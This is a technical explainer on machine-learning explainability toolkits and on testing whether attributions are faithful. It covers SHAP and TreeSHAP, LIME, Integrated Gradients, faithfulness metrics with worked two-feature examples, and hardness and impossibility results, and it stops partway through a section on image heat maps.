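# Explainability toolkits for different kinds of AI model, and how to test whether their explanations are faithful

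## Explanation methods, toolkits and what faithfulness means

Explainability research studies why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A deep neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees can be very accurate, but its calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Explainability toolkits are software libraries that apply methods from this research. A programmer supplies a trained model and an input, and the library computes an explanation, usually a list of numbers, a coloured picture or a short set of rules.

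People want different things from an explanation. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020), the paper on IBM's toolkit of the same name, gives some examples. A doctor may want to see similar patients who had the same diagnosis. A refused loan applicant wants to know the main reasons and how to reverse the decision, while a regulator wants to know how the system behaves as a whole. A developer may want to find the cases where the model's confidence is low.

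### One prediction, three explanations

A *feature attribution* explains a model's output by giving every input feature a number meant to measure how much that feature contributed. For example, a common practice task is to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If a model predicts that a particular woman does, the attribution might give 0.5 for her capital gains, 0.2 for her education and −0.1 for her working hours.

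A *rationale* is a part of the input selected as the reason for an output, without any numbers, such as "capital gains and education". Rationales are most common for text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for language-processing models, defines them as snippets that support an output. An attribution becomes a rationale once someone picks a cut-off and keeps only the highest-scoring features. *ERASER* sets the cut-off for each data set at the average length of the rationales that human annotators marked in it.

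It is also possible to use a model that people can read in the first place. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, presented one called the Explainable Boosting Machine, along with a Microsoft toolkit that contains it. Its basic formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here E[y] is the predicted value, β₀ is a constant and g is a fixed function that converts the prediction, such as a probability, to the scale on which the terms add up. Each f works as a lookup table for one feature. To predict the woman's income, the program looks up the contributions for her age and every other feature, adds them and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can plot the table for age to see where the contribution rises, or sort one person's terms to find the largest.

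The Explainable Boosting Machine lost little accuracy by being readable in tests by Nori and colleagues. On the income data, it and LightGBM, a popular program for building tree ensembles, both scored 0.928 on a scale where 1 means the model ranks every high earner above every low earner and 0.5 is chance. A random forest, another kind of tree ensemble, scored 0.903. But all five data sets in the tests were tables of 13 to 30 columns. A lookup table for each pixel of a photograph would be of little use, because a pixel means little apart from its neighbours.

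The Explainable Boosting Machine is an *inherently interpretable model*, one simple enough for people to read its rules or weights as the explanation. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the explanation of a single prediction is exact, because the prediction is the sum of the model's terms. A *post-hoc explanation*, by contrast, comes from a separate procedure run after training. Most attributions and most of the methods in the toolkits are post-hoc.

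### What a method needs from the model

A *model class* is a family of models with the same internal structure, such as tree ensembles, convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) or transformers (the networks behind today's language models). Many explanation methods work on only one class because they use structure that only that class has.

A *model-agnostic method* avoids this restriction by using only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME, one of the best known, makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and fits a small linear model to the outputs. The linear model's weights are the attribution. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that restricting machine learning to interpretable models is often a severe limitation. It favours model-agnostic methods for their flexibility, because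 treating the model as a black box leaves people free to choose the model, the form of the explanation and how the explanation represents the input.

A *model-specific method* uses a model's internal structure. For neural networks, it usually uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, and works on any differentiable model, according to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*. It does not suit tree ensembles, because their output changes in steps and their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from a network's convolutional layers, only makes sense for convolutional models, according to *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020).

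The table below gives examples of methods from six toolkits and the access each method needs. The examples come from the toolkits' papers and from documentation such as Alibi's *Introduction*, Salesforce's *Welcome to OmniXAI's documentation!* and SHAP's *API Reference*. A dash means that the toolkit's paper describes no such method. SHAP is both a library and a family of methods for computing Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a total among contributors.

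| Toolkit | Outputs only | Gradients or network layers | Tree structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Explainability 360, or AIX360 (IBM) | LIME | Contrastive Explanations Method, which finds a minimal part of the input that keeps the classification | Among its SHAP variants |
| Alibi (Seldon) | Kernel SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Tree SHAP |
| OmniXAI (Salesforce) | LIME | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM | Tree models, read directly |
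| InterpretML (Microsoft) | LIME | – | – |
| Captum (Facebook, now Meta) | Feature Ablation, which removes features and records the change | Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM | – |
| SHAP | KernelExplainer | GradientExplainer | TreeExplainer |

A toolkit can use one name for several computations that need different kinds of access to the model. In OmniXAI, the SHAP option accepts any black-box model for tabular data, but it requires a PyTorch or TensorFlow network for images and a transformer for text.

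Explanation methods are tied to model classes because access to a model's internals lets a method use less computation or give more exact results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives 2^d as the number of model runs needed to compute Shapley values exactly from outputs alone, where d is the number of features. For 30 features, that is more than a billion runs. Sampling reduces the number of runs but produces only an estimate. Tree SHAP instead works through the branches of the trees, and its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For 300 trees of depth 5, with at most 32 leaves each, that is roughly 240,000 elementary steps.

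For neural networks, the time saved is smaller and depends on the settings. Kokhlikyan and colleagues timed Integrated Gradients and Feature Ablation on one photograph with a standard image classifier. On one graphics processor, Integrated Gradients took about 42 seconds, even with 2,990 steps along its path, and Feature Ablation took 140 seconds. On eight processors, they took 15 and 22 seconds respectively.

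Shortcuts of this kind do not transfer from one class of model to another. Trees have branches that a method can follow, neural networks have gradients, and convolutional networks also have layers whose layout matches the image. When a company offers a model only through a web service, outsiders cannot access any of these, so they must use methods that need only the model's outputs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

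A toolkit will return an explanation for almost any model, but the explanation may not be true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often conflated: *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and *plausibility*, how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that is convincing but wrong.

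Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system to show that a useful explanation can be entirely unfaithful. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and their own decisions improve. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both user performance and human ratings of explanations as tests of faithfulness.

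DeYoung and colleagues found that the two properties did not always go together in real models. They scored several attribution methods on seven text data sets, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials. One method used the weights from attention, a component that weights words as the network combines them. On five of the seven data sets, attention weights agreed better than LIME's scores with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. But on all seven, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more than removing those with the highest attention weights. Many researchers had taken attention to be an explanation built into the network. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other.

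The claim is easy to check for a sum of lookup tables, because the arithmetic is the whole model. It is harder to check for designs such as the two-part models in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, in which one network extracts a snippet and another makes the prediction from the snippet alone. They treat these models as faithful by construction, since they know exactly which words the predicting network received. The predicting network's explanation is faithful in that sense, but it doesn't show why the extracting network chose those words.

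Explanations are hard to test because there is no answer key. Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its predictions with correct labels, which people can supply because they know what a cat looks like. Testing an explanation the same way would require a list of the model's true reasons. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone able to write that list would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human annotators can mark the words that justify a verdict to a person, but this doesn't show why the model reached it. Their annotations don't help when the model is wrong, and wrong outputs are often the ones that most need explaining.

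Sometimes a *ground-truth explanation* is available. A researcher who builds a model by hand, for example, knows in advance why it produces each output. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant for trained models, in which researchers add a word that gives away the label to the training texts, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. This provides a ground truth for the planted word, but not for anything else the model has learned.

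Everywhere else the tests are indirect. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to pass every test on every input, because an explanation loses information by simplifying the model. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

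### Three scores and a two-feature example

Most of the tests change the input and observe the output. They usually do this by removing features, but most models cannot run with a feature missing, so a substitute, called the *baseline*, has to take its place. For images, Kokhlikyan and colleagues mention black images, white images and the average of the two. For many other tasks, the baseline can be an input of zeros, according to *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, Captum's download page on PyPI. However, zero is not always neutral. In the income example, most people have a capital gain of zero, but an age of zero describes a newborn baby rather than a person of unknown age.

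Let s(x) be the score that the model gives its chosen answer on input x, such as a probability, and let R be a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

*Comprehensiveness* is how much the score falls when the rationale is removed. High values are good, because removing the real reasons should lower the score. *Sufficiency* is how much the score falls when only the rationale is kept. Low values are good, because the real reasons should support the answer by themselves. The name is misleading because a sufficient rationale has a low sufficiency score.

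Attributions contain numbers, so they permit a stricter test. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed *infidelity*:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change subtracted from the input. The term φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and sums the results, which gives the fall in the score that the attributions predict. The square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, and lower is better.

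Two models with two features each show how these measures behave. Features A and B both equal 1, removing a feature sets it to 0, and the rationale is A alone. One model computes "A and B", which is 1 only if both features are 1, and the other computes "A or B", which is 1 if at least one feature is 1. For infidelity, each feature has an attribution of 1/2, and the average is taken over the three possible removals (A, B, or both).

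| | Model "A and B" | Model "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Score without A | 0 | 1 |
| Score with A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness of the rationale A | 1 (best) | 0 (worst) |
| Sufficiency of the rationale A | 1 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| Infidelity of the attribution (1/2, 1/2) | 1/6 | 1/6 |

A rationale containing only A scores well on one measure and badly on the other, and the scores reverse when "and" becomes "or". Both results are correct. In the "and" model, the output depends on A, but A cannot produce it without B. In the "or" model, A is enough to produce the output, but removing A changes nothing because B is also enough. A rationale containing both features would get perfect scores on both measures in both models. More generally, any rationale that includes the whole input gets perfect scores if the model's score falls to zero when everything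 is removed. Comparisons between rationales are therefore fair only at a fixed length.

Infidelity is 1/6 for both models, so it does not distinguish them. When only A is removed, the attribution predicts a fall of 1/2, but the real fall is 1 in the "and" model and 0 in the "or" model. The squared error is 1/4 in both cases, and the same is true for B. When A and B are both removed, the predicted and real falls are both 1, so the error is 0. The average is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6. When one input is removed, the attribution underestimates the fall in the "and" model and overestimates it by the same amount in the "or" model, but squaring removes the sign of the error.

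No other pair of attributions would reduce the infidelity to zero. The lowest achievable value is 1/9, with attributions of 2/3 to each input for "and" and 1/3 to each for "or", which add up to 4/3 and 2/3 although the output changed by exactly 1. The form of the explanation causes this error, because a list of separate contributions suits a model whose features act independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption of independence behind heat maps in general, and "and" and "or" are the simplest models that violate it. The Explainable Boosting Machine can include lookup tables for pairs of features, and one such table with four cells could represent either model.

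The result also depends heavily on which changes go into the average. If the test only removes both features together, every attribution that adds up to 1 gets a perfect score, including one that gives all the credit to A. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on the changes used. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, it is the gradient. For setting one feature at a time to zero, it is occlusion, which records the fall in the model's score when each feature is blanked out. For a particular weighting of feature subsets, it is Shapley values.

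Such reversals can occur within a single model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a model with four features and used all three measures to compare three attributions for one input. The model's score was 20, and it fell by 12, 3, 2 and 1 when they removed the features one at a time. An attribution with exactly those numbers had an infidelity of 0, against 25.5 and 28 for the other two. But when they used each attribution's two highest-ranked features as its rationale, this attribution came last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. One of the others had the best sufficiency, 13, and the other had the best comprehensiveness, 19.

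Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not measurement errors that a better metric would remove, because accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim and a rationale alone does not make one. A rationale can mean that the output depends on the selected features, or that those features are enough to support the output. The right reading depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who wants to know whether deleting a misleading word would change a wrong answer is asking about dependence, which comprehensiveness measures. Someone who wants to know how little evidence the model needs to reach the same answer is asking about sufficiency.

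## Tree ensembles: exact Shapley values and what they leave open

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 60, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble combines the numbers from many trees, often hundreds. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) call trees the most popular non-linear models in use. On their three medical data sets, boosted tree ensembles predicted more accurately than linear models and neural networks. Software can compute exact Shapley values for many of these ensembles, but not for most neural networks. This makes tree ensembles useful for testing whether an exact attribution is also faithful.

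### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a total among those who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. To find one employee's share, take every possible group of colleagues, work out how much the profit rises when the employee joins them, and take a weighted average of the rises. In machine learning, features take the place of employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit:

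φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. φᵢ is therefore the average change in the model's output when feature i is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

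The "and" and "or" models from the previous section have only two orderings of their features, A and B. In the "and" model, whichever feature comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, while in the "or" model the first feature does, and the other feature adds nothing in either case. Each feature averages 1/2 in both models, so their exact attributions are identical.

Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values can distinguish "and" from "or". They form a table with a cell for every pair of features. For two features, the interaction is v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), which is 1 for "and" and −1 for "or". But a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs to inspect.

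The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only attributions with three properties, which researchers call axioms. *Local accuracy* means that the attributions plus the model's average output add up to its output for this input. *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. *Missingness* means that a feature that never changes v gets an attribution of zero.

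### Estimating attributions by sampling

LIME and KernelSHAP both work from a model's outputs alone. LIME uses altered copies of the input to fit the linear model that best approximates the original model near that input. The linear model's weights depend on how large a neighborhood counts as near, and they are generally not Shapley values.

KernelSHAP also fits a linear model, but each data point is a set of features S, and the target is v(S). It gives the greatest weight to sets that contain very few features or nearly all of them. With these weights and all 2^M sets, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. There are usually too many sets to try, so the program samples them. It also usually estimates each v(S) by averaging the model's output over background records, which supply values for the absent features. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau,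 Jaques and colleagues (2022) used 500 sampled feature sets and 100 background samples, or 50,000 model runs per explanation. For LIME, they used 100 altered copies.

Sampling also gives slightly different answers each time. Lundberg and colleagues estimated how much processor time it would take to make this noise small on a kidney-patient data set with 333 features. They required the results of repeated runs to vary by less than 1% of the tenth-largest feature's effect. Sampling the explanations for their experiments to that standard would have taken almost two days, and sampling the interaction values would have taken more than three years. They note that sampling is often practical for one explanation at a time but may not be for a whole data set.

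*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP library's approximate results with exact Shapley values for models represented as logical circuits. The two almost never ranked the features in even the same order.

### How TreeSHAP shares the work

Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm starts from a simple method for computing v(S) in a tree. At a split on a feature in S, the method follows the branch that the input takes. At any other split, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training records went each way.

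Take a tree for "A and B" that tests A first and then, if A is 1, tests B. Suppose the training records are spread evenly over the four combinations of A and B, and the input has both features equal to 1. Then v is 1/4 with no features present, 1/2 with either feature alone, and 1 with both. Feature A adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3/8, and B's is the same.

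An older shortcut, which Lundberg and colleagues attribute to Saabas, considers features only in the order the tree tests them. It would give A 1/4 and B 1/2, although the two play equal roles. Lundberg and colleagues found the same bias against features near the root in larger "and" trees.

The cost of the simple method depends on four numbers: T, the number of trees; L, the largest number of leaves in any tree; M, the number of features; and D, the greatest depth of any tree. Computing one v(S) can mean visiting all L leaves in each of T trees. Doing so for all 2^M sets and M features takes O(TLM2^M) time, where O means "in proportion to, at most, for large problems". TreeSHAP gets the same values in O(TLD²) time by handling all the sets at once:

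1. It starts with every set of features at the root. When the tree tests a feature, the sets that contain it follow the input's branch. The other sets go down both branches, divided in proportion to the training records.
2. Along each path, it stores only what share of the sets has arrived, with a separate entry for each size of set. The sizes must stay separate because the Shapley weight depends on |S|.
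3. If a path tests the same feature twice, the algorithm undoes the first update before making the second, so that the feature counts once.
4. At a leaf, it takes each feature on the path out of the stored list in turn. It then works out how much more weight reaches the leaf with the feature present than with it absent, multiplies the difference by the leaf's number, and adds the result to the feature's total.
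5. It adds up the totals from all the trees. This is valid because the Shapley values of a sum of models are the sums of their Shapley values.

A path tests at most D different features, so updating the list takes at most about D steps. Each leaf needs one update for each feature on its path, so it takes at most about D² steps. Multiplying by L leaves and T trees gives O(TLD²). The running time does not depend on M because a feature that is not on the path to a leaf cannot affect whether the input reaches that leaf.

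Lundberg and colleagues' model of the length of hospital procedures has 530 trees of depth 10 or less, so TLD² is at most about 54 million. The model has 2,185 features, so the simple method would have to go through 2^2185 sets of features. Lundberg and colleagues checked the fast algorithm against the simple one on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

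The "and" model has now had two exact attributions for the same input. Each feature got 1/2 when an absent feature was set to 0, and 3/8 when the calculation averaged over training records. For "or", the averaging method gives each feature 1/8, so it separates two models that looked the same with a baseline of zero. The results differ because v(S) has several definitions. Let x be the input, f the model and z a record from the data:

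- *Baseline* values replace the absent features with those of one fixed reference input.
- *Interventional* values replace the absent features with those of a random record z, ignoring the features that are present. So v(S) is the average of f over inputs that combine x's values for S with z's values for the rest.
- *Conditional* values use only records that agree with x on the features in S. So v(S) is the average of f(z) over records with z_S = x_S.

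Suppose that a model returns x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the input (1,1), the definitions give these results, alongside those of TreeSHAP's averaging rule on a tree that tests only x₁:

| | Interventional | Conditional | TreeSHAP's averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| v with no features present | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
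| v with x₁ present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v with x₂ present | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| v with both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The conditional and interventional calculations differ only when x₂ alone is present. Among records with x₂ = 1, x₁ is always 1, so the conditional average is 1. The interventional calculation draws x₁ at random, regardless of x₂.

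TreeSHAP's result matches the interventional one here, although Lundberg and colleagues present its averaging rule as an estimate of the conditional average. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) shows how TreeSHAP's average can differ from the conditional one, using a data set with two records each of (0,0) and (1,1) and one each of (0,1) and (1,0). The tree tests x₁ and then x₂. If only x₂ = 0 is known, the correct conditional average gives weight 2/3 to the output for (0,0) and 1/3 to that for (1,0), but TreeSHAP gives each the interventional weight of 1/2. If only x₁ = 0 is known, however, TreeSHAP uses the conditional weights, 2/3 and 1/3. Its values can therefore match neither definition, and they depend on the order of the tests. Lundberg and colleagues also provide Independent Tree SHAP, which treats the present and absent features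 as independent and so computes interventional values.

The argument for interventional values is that they describe what the model does with its inputs. The model in the example never reads x₂, so a conditional value of 1/4 for x₂ could lead a developer to look for a dependence that does not exist. Chen and colleagues point out that conditional values spread credit among correlated features even when the model does not use all of them. Conditional averages are also hard to estimate, because few or no records may match an input on many features at once.

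The argument for conditional values is that interventional values depend on inputs that may never occur. For example, a model that returns 11x₁ − 10x₂ agrees with the first model on every possible record, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, but its interventional values for (1,1) are 5.5 and −5. These come partly from running the model on (1,0) and (0,1), where it returns 11 and −10. The conditional values are still 1/4 and 1/4. A defender of interventional values could answer that the two models compute different things, and that a data-entry error might produce (1,0).

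Baseline values avoid the argument about correlation, but someone has to choose the reference input. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With a baseline of zero, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the model's predictions are identical. Using the average person as the baseline removes this problem, but that person is half male and half female, a combination that never occurs in the data.

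Interventional and conditional values agree when the features are independent. Otherwise they can differ, and Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two attributions is correct, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. The purpose of the explanation can still narrow the choice. If x₁ is a postcode and x₂ is ethnicity, a programmer who wants to know which columns the model uses needs interventional values, while an auditor worried that the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity may learn more from conditional ones.

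Correlated features cause a further problem when someone retrains the model. A tree that tests x₂ instead of x₁ would fit the data in the example equally well, and TreeSHAP would give 0 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂. Each attribution is faithful to its own tree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In this example, using the same ranking for both trees would mean being wrong for one tree or leaving the features tied.

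### Which models allow exact values

The definition of absence also affects whether computing exact Shapley values is tractable, meaning that some algorithm can do it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hardness results below mean that no such algorithm exists unless widely believed conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, are false.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. The average is easy to compute for linear regression, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. It is also easy for a tree, because every input ends in exactly one leaf, so the average is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. For a sum of trees, the average is the sum of the trees' averages, so it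 is easy to compute too.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute for logistic regression, although it is one of the simplest models in use. The proof shows that a fast way to find the model's average output would also give a fast way to count how many ways a list of whole numbers can split into two groups with equal sums. The difficulty comes from the curve that converts the model's score into a probability. The score is a weighted sum, so its Shapley values are easy to compute. Explaining the probability can therefore take much more computation than explaining the score.

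When features are dependent, conditional Shapley values can be hard to compute for almost any model. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this even for a model that just returns one of its inputs, when the probabilities come from the data set. So no correction to TreeSHAP could make it compute exact conditional values for such data in polynomial time, unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false.

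*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to baseline and interventional values. The table combines its results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues.

| Model | Baseline and interventional values | Conditional values, independent features | Conditional values, probabilities taken from a data set |
|---|---|---|---|
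| Linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that add up their trees' outputs | Tractable | Tractable | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that classify by majority vote | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Voting makes exact Shapley values harder to compute because a majority vote is not a sum of the trees' outputs. In their proof, Marzouk and colleagues take a logical formula made of m conditions, build a tree for each condition that outputs 1 if the condition holds, and add m − 1 trees that always output 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees then requires every condition to hold, so a certain feature gets a positive Shapley value only if some input satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether such an input exists is famously hard. An ensemble that adds up its trees' scores before choosing a class avoids this difficulty, as long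 as the explanation is of the total score rather than the final class.

Most results for neural networks show that exact Shapley values are hard to compute. As Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) recount in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, this is true even for a single sigmoid neuron with inputs of 0 and 1. They also studied binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1. Exact values are hard to compute for these networks even with one hidden layer, but become tractable if the number of neurons per layer is limited. The running time of their method grows in proportion to R^W times a polynomial in the other dimensions, where W is the width of the network and R is the largest number of matching inputs that any neuron needs to switch on. With R = 10, R^W is 1,000 for a width of 3 and 10^100 for a width of 100, so the method is impractical for wide networks, even those with few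 layers.

### Whether the axioms guarantee faithfulness

Lundberg and colleagues call Shapley values "optimal" because of the axioms they satisfy. They also compared eight explanation methods on 21 measures, and TreeExplainer, the tool that contains TreeSHAP, did best overall on the kidney data and two synthetic data sets. But the measures were not all independent evidence, because they included speed, local accuracy and a guarantee of consistency, which TreeSHAP has by design. In a separate test, Shapley values matched the explanations that most people gave for 12 simple scenarios, which supports the values' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

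Huang and Marques-Silva argue that exact Shapley values can mislead. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee the output, whatever the values of the other features. They call a feature *irrelevant* if it belongs to no such set. One of their examples is the model

(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₁ and x₃)

For the input (1,0,1), the output is 0. The only minimal set of feature values that guarantees this output is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so x₃ is irrelevant. But if every combination of inputs is equally likely, x₃ still gets a Shapley value of 1/8, which is smaller in magnitude than the −1/4 for x₁ and −3/8 for x₂. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions for which an irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva also found relevant features with a Shapley value of zero.

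This does not violate the axioms. Missingness requires a value of zero only for features that never change v, and x₃ does change it. If nothing else is known, learning that x₃ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4. In one sense x₃ also matters for this particular input, since changing x₁ to 0 would change the output to 1 only because x₃ is 1. Huang and Marques-Silva would reply that someone who asks why the output was 0 needs only the rule "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then 0", and that a nonzero value for x₃ suggests it is part of the reason, although the rule doesn't use it. The two sides define importance differently, so the examples refute the claim that a nonzero Shapley value identifies a feature needed to guarantee the output, but not the claim that it measures an average contribution. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure that always gives irrelevant features zero, but it requires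 a list of all the smallest sufficient sets, which they expect to be hard to produce for complex models.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested another common reading, that an attribution predicts what happens if the feature changes. Their theorems cover every method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

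A feature can have the same attribution in two trees that respond differently when it changes. Suppose the trees use only one feature, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal chance, and the input has the value 2. The first tree returns 0, 1, 2 and 1 for the four values, and the second returns 2, 1, 0 and 1. Both return 1 for this input and 1 on average, so by completeness the feature's attribution is 0 in both. Yet raising the feature from 2 to 3 raises the first tree's output and lowers the second's. The attribution would also be 0 for a tree that always returned 1.

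The general proof works in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues keep the model's behaviour near the input fixed and change it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value they like. The attribution then cannot show whether a model rises or falls near the input. Formally, for any test that uses only the attributions, they prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case chances, over all models, of correctly recognising each of two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Random guessing already reaches the theorem's limit, so no such test can beat it. The theorem requires a class of models that can form simple shapes out of straight pieces, as many neural networks can. Trees produce steps, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, but the example above shows that they can have the same problem.

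A worst-case result over all possible models may not reflect the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on neural networks for five tabular and three image data sets. They tested how well the attributions predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, which fits their focus on the area around the input. On images, every method was close to guessing. The experiments did not include tree ensembles, so how large the problem is for trained tree ensembles remains unknown.

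People use Shapley values to predict changes, even though the values compare an output with an average and are not meant to predict small changes. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

They advise defining the question and then testing the model directly. In one of their examples, a user wants to know whether any of 10 features, such as the pixels of a watermark, affects the output. If the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs of the model detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single feature of a tree ensemble, a direct test can be exact. With the other features held fixed, the output can change only at the thresholds where some tree tests that feature, so trying one value in each interval the thresholds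 define is enough.

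## Image classifiers: heat maps and the tests applied to them

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An attribution with a score for each number is too long to read as a list, so software draws it over the picture as a *heat map*, also called a saliency map, with the most important regions in the strongest colours.

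Heat maps are easy to misjudge by eye. Suppose a network correctly recognises a bird, but the heat map highlights the branch under it. Either the map is wrong or the network relies on branches. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that people cannot confidently tell which. Since 2018, researchers have proposed tests that do not depend on how a map looks.

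### Gradients, saturation and Integrated Gradients

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "cat" or "ship". The simplest heat map shows the gradient of one class's score with respect to each pixel value. Software computes this gradient by working backwards from the score through every layer, as in training, so the whole network must be differentiable.

A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, which causes a problem called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

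f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that x does not matter, but if x were 0, the output would be 0 instead of 1. Similarly, a classifier's cat score can level off once a picture contains plenty of evidence of a cat.

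Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the score, i is the feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, a program averages the gradient over a series of steps, typically 20 to 300. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and four steps at x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/2. Multiplying this average by 2, the distance from the baseline to the input, gives x an attribution of 1.

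This equals f(2) − f(0), so completeness holds. It always holds for Integrated Gradients, because adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′).

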